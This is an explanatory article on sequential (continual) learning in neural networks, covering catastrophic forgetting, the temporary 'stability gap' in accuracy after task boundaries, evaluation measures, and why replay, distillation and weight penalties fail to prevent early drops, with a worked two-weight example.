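# Representation drift at task boundaries in sequential learning, and slowly updated reference models as a way to limit it

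## What is sequential learning, and what happens at a task boundary?

Sequential learning, which most of the literature calls continual or lifelong learning, means training one model on data that arrive in stages, where the kind of data changes from one stage to the next. In ordinary training, a developer gathers all the data beforehand and shuffles them, so every kind of example appears throughout. In sequential learning, the model has only the current data and perhaps a small store of older examples, but by the end it should be able to handle everything in the sequence.

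Neural networks are bad at sequential learning. When trained further on new data alone, they lose much of what they could do before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that practitioners therefore tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, which is expensive. Developers now rarely train a network only once, so the need for sequential learning keeps coming up. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a pretrained language model that developers adapt to follow instructions and a classifier that they update for its next task.

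Researchers mostly study the problem by dividing the data into tasks. A task is a stretch of training in which the data come from one fixed distribution, and a task boundary is the moment the data switch from one task to the next. For example, with MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, task A could consist of 0s and 1s, and task B of 2s and 3s. The network trains on task A until it reliably tells 0s from 1s, and then trains only on task B.

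### Features, the output layer and a gradient step

An image classifier has two parts. The bulk of the network, layer upon layer, turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features (also called the representation). A single final layer, the output layer or head, turns the features into one score per class. Michel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Prototypes and Class-Wise Hypergradients for Online Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, write this as

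scores = h(x)ᵀ W

where h(x) is the feature list for image x and W is a table of weights with one column per class. To get the score for "0", one multiplies each feature by the matching entry in the column for "0" and adds up the products. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

So an answer depends on how well the features and columns fit each other. If the features of an old image of a 0 change while the column for "0" stays the same, the score changes too, and the model may now classify the image as a 1. This can happen even if new columns fitted to the changed features would separate 0s from 1s perfectly. The same error can occur when the columns change and the features stay the same, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases.

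Training adjusts the weights in both parts by gradient descent. A loss function puts a number on how wrong the network's answers are for a small batch of images; in classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. One gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

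new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the current batch

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training consists of many of these steps. The problems at task boundaries start because the formula uses only the images in the current batch.

### Why training on task B overwrites task A

Before the boundary, the weights settle at a point where the loss on task A is low. After the boundary, each training step lowers the loss on the 2s and 3s by changing the same weights that process the 0s and 1s.

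How much harm this does depends on the direction of the change. At the end of task A, the loss on A is near a minimum, so its gradient is close to zero and a tiny step in any direction barely changes the loss. Farther from the minimum, the loss curves upward, gently in some directions and steeply in others. A small displacement d of the weights raises the loss on A by roughly ½ dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and describes its curvature. A displacement along a steep direction may ruin performance on A, even if one of the same length along a flat direction would barely affect it. The gradient of task B's loss contains no information about H, so plain gradient descent on B moves the weights along steep and flat directions alike.

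Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but many expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, found that the damage could be severe. They trained a small network on the seventeen addition facts that involve a one, such as 4 + 1, and then on the seventeen that involve a two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that after fifteen learning trials on the twos, the network answered none of the ones correctly. People who learn two conflicting lists of word pairs in turn lose the first list only gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this contrast. Catastrophic forgetting,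 or catastrophic interference, is now the standard name for a network's rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

The same network can learn all four digits if the digits of both tasks are mixed together throughout training, so it is not too small for both tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a large network has so many equivalent weight settings that a good solution for task B probably exists close to the one for task A. If they are right, the difficulty is in reaching that solution, because gradient descent on B alone will find some solution for B but has no preference for the nearby one. French describes the weight space between solutions as containing "weight cliffs", places where even a small change to the weights radically disrupts earlier learning.

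### Three settings, depending on what the test demands

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings by whether the task label is available at test time and, if it is not, whether the network has to work it out. The same four digits can illustrate all of them.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task label along with the image at test time. Given an image and the label "task B", it only has to choose between 2 and 3. Designers can therefore give each task its own output layer. They could even give each task its own network, which would prevent forgetting. The difficulty in this setting is sharing features between tasks so that learning one helps with another.

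In domain-incremental learning, the network answers the same question in every task, but about different images. For example, it might learn to sort digits into even and odd, first with 0s and 1s and later with 2s and 3s. It gets no task label at test time and doesn't need one, because both tasks have the same two answers. Both tasks also share a single output layer with two columns, so training on the 2s changes the column used to classify the 0s.

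In class-incremental learning, the network has to identify the digit from all four options without a task label. It must tell a 0 from a 2 although the two never appeared in the same task. Van de Ven and colleagues write that discriminating between classes that never occur together in training has proved very hard for deep networks, especially when storing old examples is not allowed. Softmax adds another difficulty because its probabilities sum to one. A training step that raises the probability of "2" on an image must lower the combined probability of the other digits, and task B includes no 0s or 1s to counteract this.

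Two similar terms are easy to confuse. "Task-based" learning only means that the data arrive task by task with clear boundaries, while "task-incremental" learning means that the model is given the task label at test time. Any of the three settings can have sharp or gradual boundaries.

### Passes through the data, and the shape of the boundary

In offline training, the network can go through the current task's data many times before the next task begins. In online training, it sees each example only once, usually in small batches. *LibContinual* (2025), a library for comparing continual learning methods, treats repeated passes as an assumption that needs testing, because they can hide how poorly a method learns from limited exposure. The difference between offline and online training also affects how much a temporary fall in accuracy matters. A hundred bad steps after a boundary are a small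 part of an offline task that lasts tens of thousands of steps, but a large part of an online task that lasts a few hundred.

Boundaries differ too. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe every case with one formula, in which each training example comes from a mixture of the tasks:

example ~ Σₜ πₜ Dₜ

where Dₜ is the data distribution of task t and πₜ is the probability, at that point in training, of drawing from it. At a sharp boundary the probability of task B jumps from 0 to 1. At a gradual one the 0s and 1s thin out while the 2s and 3s become common. *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark for learning on graph-structured data, adds some intermediate shapes, among them mixing that occurs only in a short window around the boundary and a faint background of every task throughout the stream.

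Many protective methods act at the task boundary, for example by saving a copy of the network. If the boundary is unclear or unannounced, these methods have no obvious moment at which to act. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stream of data contains no tasks until a researcher divides it. No one division is privileged, and a finer or coarser one changes the measured forgetting. A fall in accuracy at the task boundary therefore depends partly on how the experiment was designed.

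### Replay, weight penalties and distillation

The most widely used protection is replay. The learner keeps some examples from earlier tasks in a memory buffer and mixes them into later training. The total loss is then the loss on the new data plus the loss on the replayed data. With a few hundred stored 0s and 1s, the gradient during task B again contains information about task A. Replay requires storage and computing time, and a small buffer only roughly represents the full data.

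A different approach stores old weights in place of old images. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, aᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much task A counts. They compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. The stiffness Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss. The springs are thus stiffest where the loss on task A curves most steeply. If all the springs had the same stiffness, they would hold back the unimportant weights as well and leave too little room for task B. The method keeps just one stiffness value per weight, so it ignores the way weights interact.

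Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs or features of another, the teacher. It constrains what the student computes but leaves its individual weights free to change. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) uses the old network as the teacher. Before training on task B, the method runs the new images through the old network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. It then trains the network to classify the new images correctly while still reproducing the recorded probabilities. In the digit example, the old network might rate a certain 3 as 70% "0" and 30% "1", and the updated network should keep that ratio between the two old classes. Although the image is neither digit, matching these probabilities constrains the old mapping from images to scores without storing any 0s or 1s, provided the new images resemble the old ones closely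 enough to use the same parts of the network. Later methods also apply distillation to stored examples, or match features instead of class probabilities.

All of these methods use some record of the past to constrain the working model. For weight penalties and distillation, the record is usually a copy of the network saved at the end of the previous task and kept frozen while the working model continues to train.

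### Stability against plasticity

Stability is a network's ability to preserve what it has already learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Protecting one can limit the other because both depend on the same weights. A network frozen after learning to recognize 0s and 1s keeps its accuracy on those digits but never learns to recognize a 2. A network without protection can learn the 2 but can forget the 0s and 1s. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these failures because, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi observe, a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed. The learning rate, the strength of the penalty on changing weights, and the emphasis on replayed examples all shift the balance between stability and plasticity.

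Drift in a network's features is not harmful in itself, though, so the ideal network is not the one that changes as little as possible. Patil and colleagues separate the parts of a network that old and new tasks can share from the parts that conflict with the new task, and argue that good adaptation preserves the shared parts and changes the conflicting ones. A detector for curved strokes, for example, is useful for both 0s and 2s, so if training on task B sharpens it, the features of the old 0s will change for the better.

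Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* that a network trained on task A alone tends to settle on the simplest features that suffice for A. Features that would have served both tasks may never form, in which case perfect retention cannot help. If this is right, even a learner with ideal stability and plasticity would perform somewhat worse than one trained on all the data together, and holding old features in place can close only part of the gap between sequential and joint training.

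The neuroscientific theory of complementary learning systems, which Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) review in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, describes one way to ease the conflict. In this theory, the hippocampus learns new information quickly and replays it over time to the neocortex, which learns slowly and retains it for the long term. A loose analogue in machine learning is to keep two copies of a network, where gradient descent updates the first at full speed and the second changes more slowly, usually as a moving average of the first copy's weights.

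Whether that helps at a task boundary depends on what goes wrong there. Accuracy on the 0s and 1s may collapse within a few training steps of the first 2s and then partly recover. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named this pattern the stability gap in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*. Do the features change during those steps, or the output layer, or both? Can a slower copy of the network limit the change while still letting the working model learn the new task?

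## How large is the drop on earlier tasks, and where has it been found?

For years, researchers tested sequential learners only at the end of each task, which De Lange and colleagues suspect is why the stability gap went unnoticed until 2022. For example, a network might finish task A with 98% accuracy on the digits 0 and 1, fall to 40% on them a few updates into task B, and recover to 92% by the end of task B. Tests at the end of each task would show only the 98% and the 92%, the same results as for a network whose accuracy declined gradually from 98% to 92%.

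The alternative is continual evaluation, which means testing the network on all earlier tasks at short intervals during training, or, in the strictest case, after every update. This takes a lot of computation. With testing after every update, a task of 500 updates needs 500 rounds of testing instead of one, and each new task adds another test set to every round. De Lange and colleagues found that using 1,000 random test images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test set, while using 100 gave noisier results. They also point out that one processor can test a copy of the network while another continues training.

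### Minimum accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Let A(i, n) be the accuracy on task i after update n, and suppose the network is now learning task k. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest accuracy that each earlier task has reached since the network finished learning it, and averages these low points:

minimum accuracy = 1/(k − 1) × Σᵢ minₙ A(i, n)

The sum runs over the k − 1 earlier tasks, and n runs over all the tested updates from the end of task i to the present. The low points of different tasks need not fall at the same moment. Worst-case accuracy brings in the current task, weighted as one task among k:

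worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × A(k, now) + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy

The example continues with a third task, the 4s and 5s. When it begins, accuracy on the 0s and 1s falls again, this time to 55%, and ends at 90%. Accuracy on the 2s and 3s falls from 96% to 60% and ends at 91%. Accuracy on the 4s and 5s ends at 97%. Final average accuracy, the usual score, is (90 + 91 + 97)/3 = 92.7%. Minimum accuracy is (40 + 60)/2 = 50%, because accuracy on the 0s and 1s was lowest during task B, at 40%. Worst-case accuracy is 97/3 + (2/3) × 50 = 65.7%. At the end of a task, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed final average accuracy, since no task can end below its minimum.

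Both measures are just as low for a network that forgets permanently as for one that recovers, so a reader also needs the final accuracy to distinguish the two. Neither measures how long the drop lasts. The lowest of several hundred noisy readings will also be somewhat low by chance, especially with a small test set.

Two other measures address some of these gaps. Windowed forgetting, also from De Lange and colleagues, is the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests, often ten. Average anytime accuracy extends the usual average to tests taken throughout training, so a long drop lowers it more than a brief one. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) uses it alongside worst-case accuracy.

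### Replay networks, tested after every update

De Lange and colleagues tested replay first because it usually works better than weight penalties. Three of their benchmarks are class-incremental. Split-MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks, Split-CIFAR10 divides ten kinds of vehicle and animal into five tasks, and Split-MiniImagenet divides 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks. The fourth, Mini-DomainNet, is domain-incremental, with the same 126 classes appearing first as clip art, then as paintings, photographs and sketches.

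The digit experiments used a plain network with two hidden layers of 400 units, and the rest used a slimmed-down version of ResNet-18, a standard image network. Training took 200 to 500 updates per task. Each update used equal numbers of new and replayed images, and the buffer held 1,000 to 10,000 images, depending on the benchmark. The learning rate and the weight on replay were chosen to give the best final average accuracy, so the replay networks were well tuned by the usual standard.

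The table gives minimum accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a network that trained on each new task with no protection.

| Benchmark | Replay, tested every update | Replay, tested every 1,000 updates | No protection, tested every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 73.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
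| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6 | 16.5 | 4.9 |

On Split-CIFAR10, accuracy on every earlier task fell to zero at some point in every run, so at its worst the replay network was no better than the unprotected one. Zero is below what random guessing would give, so the network must have been assigning every old image to some other class, presumably a new one. Accuracy also fell quickly, with the steepest drop within ten updates averaging 71 points.

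Final average accuracy on Split-MiniImagenet was 32.9%, against a minimum of 0.5%. These two figures alone don't show that much of the loss was permanent. De Lange and colleagues report that earlier tasks ended on average 32.3 points below their accuracy just after the network had learned them. A typical earlier task therefore started at roughly 63%, fell to zero or nearly zero, and ended at about 31%, regaining about half of what it had lost.

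Sparse testing hides the drop most on Split-MNIST, where testing every 1,000 updates gives a misleadingly high minimum of 91.3%. The minimum rises less on Split-MiniImagenet, from 0.5% to 3.6%, probably because lasting forgetting there was severe enough that even infrequent tests recorded low values. On Split-CIFAR10, even testing every 100 updates missed the fourth task's fall to zero in two of the five runs.

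### What makes the drop larger or smaller

De Lange and colleagues built Rotated-MNIST to vary how much tasks differ. Each of its three tasks contains all ten digits, turned by a fixed angle relative to the task before. When they raised the angle from 10 to 80 degrees, with a buffer of 1,000 images, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but minimum accuracy fell nearly four times as much, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Measuring only final accuracy would therefore understate the harm from the larger rotation.

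Similar tasks can interfere more than dissimilar ones. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports that on Split-CIFAR10, where the first task consists of two kinds of vehicle, the network forgot little of that task while learning animals and more when the last task brought new vehicles. Similarity may do harm when new classes arrive because a new class that resembles an old one competes with it for the same images. This differs from Rotated-MNIST, where the labels stay the same and only the images change.

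Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also found that the size of the drop depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They kept all the old data available and tested the first task after every update. On Split-MNIST, first-task accuracy at the ends of tasks averaged 99.0% both with and without momentum, a common technique that carries part of the previous update into the next one. Its low points averaged 72.5% with momentum and 95.9% without. On Split-CIFAR10, the low points were 52.8% with momentum and 68.7% without, while end-of-task accuracy was about 89% either way. But on Domain CIFAR-100, where the classes to predict stay fixed, the low points were about 50% under all three standard optimisers they tried. The 2022 experiments all used momentum or the related optimiser Adam, so part of the drop in those experiments may come from that choice, though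 the share varies with the benchmark.

The size of the replay buffer affects the recovery in accuracy more than the initial drop. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on Split-MNIST with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 stored images, and with every image kept. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped in all four networks, though less in the one with every image. Networks with smaller buffers recovered less accuracy afterwards. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) also found a severe drop with all old data available.

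The drop can occur even without a change of task. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, split three image datasets into ten chunks each, with the same mix of classes in every chunk, and trained a ResNet-18 on one chunk at a time, with and without replay. Test accuracy fell suddenly at the start of new chunks in five of the six cases. The exception was CIFAR-10 without replay, where they think general noise hid the drops. Their result makes it harder to blame the drop entirely on conflict between tasks, since the old and new images came from the same distribution.

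### Other methods, other data

Replay is not the only method with the problem. De Lange and colleagues tested four others:

- Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores old examples and uses them to correct each update. If a step would raise the loss on a stored task, GEM replaces it with the closest step that would not.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) are the distillation method and the weight penalty described earlier.
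- Synaptic Intelligence (SI) is a second weight penalty of the same general kind as EWC.

All four methods showed a drop on earlier tasks. GEM's result is perhaps the most surprising, because the method is designed to stop the loss on old tasks from rising, yet its drop on Split-MNIST was larger than that of ordinary replay. LwF, EWC and SI dropped on Rotated-MNIST at 80 degrees and also on a task-incremental Split-MNIST, where each task had its own output layer. The drop can therefore occur even when old and new classes don't compete for the same scores. De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop in most of these methods to a protective gradient that is close to zero just after the boundary, but they leave open what causes it in GEM.

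Results are similar in the online setting. In a single pass through Split-MNIST with replay, the steepest drop in accuracy was nearly 40 points within ten updates, while the standard forgetting score was only 5%. On Split-CIFAR10, final average accuracy was 41.8%, and accuracy on every earlier task fell to zero at some point. De Lange and colleagues also found drops in speech recognition. They trained a network on two new spoken words per task, with 100 stored clips per word, and accuracy on old words dropped clearly after every boundary.

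Methods that reserve a fixed part of the network for each task and never change it again cannot have a stability gap, because later learning cannot disturb the earlier tasks. It cannot improve them either, and these methods need to know which task an image belongs to.

In 2026, Patil and colleagues again saw the drop on Split-CIFAR10 when they switched tasks abruptly. They treat it as a separate problem from final forgetting.

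### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, so its training data depend on its own behaviour. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested whether the stability gap also occurs in this setting.

Pusch and colleagues used two simple control problems. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. InvertedPendulum is much the same, but the agent can also adjust the strength of the push. In both, four numbers describe the state of the system. The researchers made three tasks from each problem by multiplying these numbers by a different random orthogonal matrix for each task, which rotates or mirrors them without losing information. The physics and rewards stay the same, so only the agent's observations change. The agent also receives a label for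 the current task.

Pusch and colleagues trained four standard algorithms: DQN and SAC-D on CartPole, and DDPG and SAC on InvertedPendulum. DQN learns the value of each action, and the others also learn a separate policy for choosing actions. Agents kept practising every task met so far, with equal shares of experience from each, so a lack of old data could not explain any drop. The researchers tested performance on all tasks every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of a task, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

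All four algorithms dropped sharply on an earlier task after at least one of the two boundaries, though not necessarily both, and then recovered partly or completely. Pusch and colleagues plot average return but do not tabulate the depth of the drops, so the study is better evidence that the drop exists than of how large it is. The pattern remained when the agents kept their optimiser state and stored experience across the boundary, when the exploration settings were reset, and when the mean over seeds was replaced with an average less sensitive to outliers.

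The agents were then tested at points along a straight line between their weights at the end of one task and their weights at the end of the next. For SAC and SAC-D, performance on the first task stayed close to its old level all along that line, even though it had dropped sharply during training. The weights could therefore have moved between the two points without the sharp drop, but they followed a different path during training. For DQN and DDPG, performance was also poor along part of the straight line.

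These are toy problems, and the tasks differ in only one respect. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and reported minimum accuracy, but tested only nine times per task, with about 160,000 frames of play between tests. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained on that game alone. On six Atari games in sequence, DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, had forgotten the earlier games by the end, with an average of −0.03 and a minimum of −0.25. ARROW, the same agent with a second replay buffer holding a random sample of all past experience, scored 0.55 on both measures.

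That looks like no temporary drop, but the tests were so far apart that they could easily have missed a short one. ARROW's results on variants of CoinRun, a platform game, are similarly unclear. In one task order it showed no lasting forgetting and ended at 1.12, but its minimum was 0.81. This could be a drop with full recovery or just noisy play, and nine tests per task are too few to tell which. ARROW's results illustrate why *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues for measuring performance throughout transitions.

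### How much comes back

Accuracy recovers almost completely when the network has plenty of old data and the tasks are easy. On Split-MNIST with all the old images available, accuracy on the first task returned to about 99%. Recovery is only partial in harder replay experiments such as Split-MiniImagenet, where the network regained about half of the lost accuracy. According to Lee and Storkey, accuracy usually settles somewhat below its old level.

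Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks often never recovers, which counts as ordinary catastrophic forgetting rather than a stability gap. The unprotected network on Split-MNIST ended with an average accuracy of 19.5%, about what near-perfect accuracy on the last of five tasks and zero on the other four would give. GEM's accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 fell almost to zero, rose briefly and then declined again.

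Some networks recover a little without seeing any old data. On Mini-DomainNet, the published averages imply that the unprotected network's accuracy on earlier domains ended at about 11%, after low points averaging 4.9%. The classes are the same in every domain, so learning to recognise a sketched dog presumably helps the network somewhat in recognising a painted one.

Language models show the same range of outcomes. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 fictional people, then trained it on 20,000 new people without replay. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps, and recovered only to about 20% over the following tens of thousands of steps. They also trained an existing chat model, LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct, on eight varied tasks in turn. Accuracy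 on some tasks fell as far as zero, then rebounded during later training.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that the choice of new data can determine whether such a rebound occurs. They trained a model on two sets of facts with different ranges of answers, and then on new facts alone. When the new answers came from the second set's range, recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. When they came from both ranges, recall of both old sets declined steadily. Developers therefore can't rely on recall recovering without replay.

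### Why a temporary drop matters

A drop that fully reverses does little harm if a developer trains the network offline and releases it only after training, because users never see the network at its worst. The drop matters more when the network answers requests while it learns, as online learners often do. For a few dozen updates, such a system may be wrong about nearly everything it used to know, and ordinary end-of-task tests would not detect this. De Lange and colleagues are most concerned about safety-critical uses. They add that someone who controls part of the incoming data could deliberately cause a sudden shift to make the system fail at a chosen moment.

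Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues also write that, because each update carries this risk, operators tend to update their models less often or retrain them from scratch, and so lose much of the benefit of sequential learning.

There is only weak evidence so far that a network ends up more accurate if it avoids the drop and so has nothing to relearn. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed an optimiser that raised the average low point in first-task accuracy on Split-MNIST from 72.5% to 97.6%, but end-of-task accuracy stayed at 99.0%. On Split-CIFAR10, the low point rose by almost 27 points and end-of-task accuracy by about one. For now, the main reason to prevent the drop is to protect anyone using the network while its accuracy is reduced.

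## Why does accuracy fall even when old examples are replayed?

Just after a task boundary, a replay network typically sees as many old images as new ones in every batch, but its accuracy on earlier tasks can still fall. In experiments that De Lange and colleagues ran in 2022, it fell to zero on Split-CIFAR10. Their explanation is that the old images contribute almost nothing to the first few updates.

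### Two gradients in one update

De Lange and colleagues split the gradient into two parts:

gradient = α × new-task gradient + (1 − α) × old-task gradient

The new-task gradient, also called the plasticity gradient, improves performance on the current task. The old-task gradient, or stability gradient, comes from the protective method, so a network without protection doesn't have one. Its source is the loss on stored images in replay, the mismatch with the teacher in distillation, and the penalty itself in weight-penalty methods.

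The factor α sets the weight of each part, but equal weights don't make the two gradients equally long. If one is a hundred times longer than the other, it almost entirely determines the direction of the update.

At a task boundary, new examples can produce much larger gradients than replayed ones. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the gradient on each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network has finished task A, where it learned to distinguish 0s from 1s, and gives a stored image of a 0 a probability of 0.99 for "0". The gradient on that score is −0.01. When the first image of a 2 arrives, the network gives "0" a probability of 0.98 and "2" a probability of 0.001, because it has only been trained to choose between 0 and 1. The gradients on those two scores are +0.98 and −0.999, about a hundred times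 the size of the gradient from the stored image.

The first updates therefore raise the score for "2" and lower the score for "0", for old images as well as new ones, because the same weights produce the scores for both. After a few updates, the network may give the stored 0 a probability of only 0.05 for "0". The image's gradient on that score is now −0.95, which is large enough to counteract the updates from the new images, but it has grown because the network already misclassifies the image. De Lange and colleagues conclude that replay preserves old abilities at least partly by relearning them, whereas researchers had assumed that it maintained them throughout.

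With more than two tasks, the argument requires the gradient to be near zero for everything in the buffer. De Lange and colleagues cite earlier work that found near-zero gradients in replay networks, and they saw much the same when they measured the length of the old-task gradient on Split-MNIST over the first 50 updates of each task. A small buffer probably makes this more likely, because the network trains on the same few hundred images repeatedly and can fit them almost perfectly, even if it still misclassifies unseen images of the same classes.

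Distillation from a snapshot teacher gives an old-task gradient of exactly zero at the task boundary, because the student begins task B as an identical copy of the teacher and their outputs match on every image. A gradient appears only after the student has moved away from the teacher.

Weight penalties behave the same way. Elastic weight consolidation adds a gradient of λFᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ) for weight i. At the start of task B, the weight θᵢ still equals its old value aᵢ, so this gradient is zero however large λ is. The penalty begins to resist change only after the weight has moved.

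Patil and colleagues provide some support for this account. When they gradually increased the new task's weight in the loss, accuracy fell less, as one would expect if an imbalance between the gradients causes the drop.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama-3B on a further 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens and later rose above its starting level, while its predictions of medical text improved throughout. They infer that the model was learning medicine from the start but had temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions, because no gradient protected that ability. But their training loss had no separate term for old data, so they had no old-task gradient to measure. They relied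 on the relative size of weight changes, which were at first more than 1.35 times as large in the bottom layers as in the top ones, and many other things could produce that pattern.

### A worked example with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to produce a drop and a full recovery. Let its answer to an old example be a − b, where the correct answer is 0, and its answer to a new example be a, where the correct answer is 1. The losses are

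old loss = ½(a − b)²

new loss = ½(a − 1)²

Training on the old task has left the model at a = b = 0, where the old loss is zero and the new loss is ½. The two tasks don't conflict, since a = b = 1 solves both.

The old loss here can represent any of the three kinds of protection. Replaying the old example gives ½(a − b)². Distillation on that example with a squared error gives the same loss, because the snapshot also outputs 0. A weight penalty that uses the full curvature matrix gives this loss too.

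Gradient descent on the sum of the losses, with learning rate η, changes the weights as follows:

a ← a + η[(1 − a) − (a − b)]

b ← b + η(a − b)

The new loss moves only a. The old loss moves both weights towards each other when they differ. With η = 0.01, the first step takes a to 0.01 and leaves b at 0. On the second step, the new loss pulls a upwards with a force of 0.99, and the old loss pulls it back with a force of 0.01. The table shows what happens next.

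| Step | a | b | a − b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 30 | 0.230 | 0.033 | 0.197 | 0.019 | 0.296 |
| 85 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.276 | 0.038 | 0.152 |
| 200 | 0.662 | 0.456 | 0.206 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| 400 | 0.843 | 0.747 | 0.097 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

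The error on the old example, a − b, rises to just over 0.27 and then falls back towards zero. It rises while a moves faster than b. It peaks when the remaining pull of the new loss, 1 − a, has shrunk to twice the error, and b then catches up.

The sum of the two losses falls at every step. By step 85 it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.19, even though the old loss is then at its highest. Gradient descent is minimizing this sum correctly, but the route that lowers it fastest leads away from the old solution before coming back.

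The parameters could have moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1) without raising the old loss, which is zero everywhere on the straight line a = b between them. The old loss is flat along this line and curves steeply across it. The first step changes only a, so it moves equally along the line and across it.

Slower training does not lower the peak, which is still about 0.275 with arbitrarily small steps. The drop just takes more steps. Giving the old loss ten times the weight lowers the peak to about 0.045, because b then stays closer to a. In this example the extra weight only slows learning of the new task, but in a real network, where the tasks usually conflict to some extent, it would also leave the new task less well learned.

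*GeoMerge-OPD* (2026), a paper on combining robot skills, has a similar pair of examples in an appendix. In the first, a model trains from scratch on two tasks that have a common solution, but their inputs share a direction that is A times as strong as the direction that distinguishes them. The shared direction dominates the first update, which makes one task worse. With a learning rate of 1/A², that task remains worse than at the start for roughly 0.4 × A² steps. If A is 10, its loss jumps from 0.5 to 1.10 on the first step and takes about 40 steps to fall back below 0.5. A more lopsided loss surface therefore slows recovery, which may be one reason why large networks can take thousands of updates to recover. In the second example, one task starts with zero loss and zero gradient, like a robot that has already learned to stay in place. A single update for the other task is enough to disturb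 it.

### What a zero gradient leaves out

Without an old-task gradient, nothing opposes the network's updates at the boundary, but this doesn't explain how accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 could fall by 71 points within ten updates. Near a minimum of the old loss, small steps increase that loss only slightly unless it curves steeply in their direction.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the role of curvature by pretraining two language models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens. One used a standard optimiser, and the other used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where the loss stays low under small disturbances. They then fine-tuned both on computer code. When the two models had equal loss on the code, the loss on text like the pretraining data had risen by 0.5 in the standard model and by 0.1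 in the sharpness-aware one. They measured forgetting after fine-tuning, so this is evidence that flatness reduces forgetting in general, but only indirect evidence about the temporary drop in accuracy.

The curvature at the boundary also describes the loss only near the weights at that point. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that bounds on forgetting based on this curvature become meaningless if the weights move so far that the quadratic approximation fails. That may happen quickly at a boundary. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues measured the curvature of the first task's loss after each of the first 50 updates on the second task of Split-MNIST, and it rose with every optimiser they tried. An estimate of forgetting based on the curvature at the boundary would then be too low.

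Momentum adds to the problem because it keeps the network moving along earlier gradients as well as the current one. In the two-weight example, adding momentum of 0.9 raises the peak of *a* − *b* from 0.28 to 0.44. Momentum of 0.9 also makes steps about ten times as large in the long run, but this accounts for only a small part of the increase, since plain gradient descent with ten times the learning rate reaches only 0.29. Most of the increase occurs because earlier gradients keep raising *a* after the old loss has begun to pull it back.

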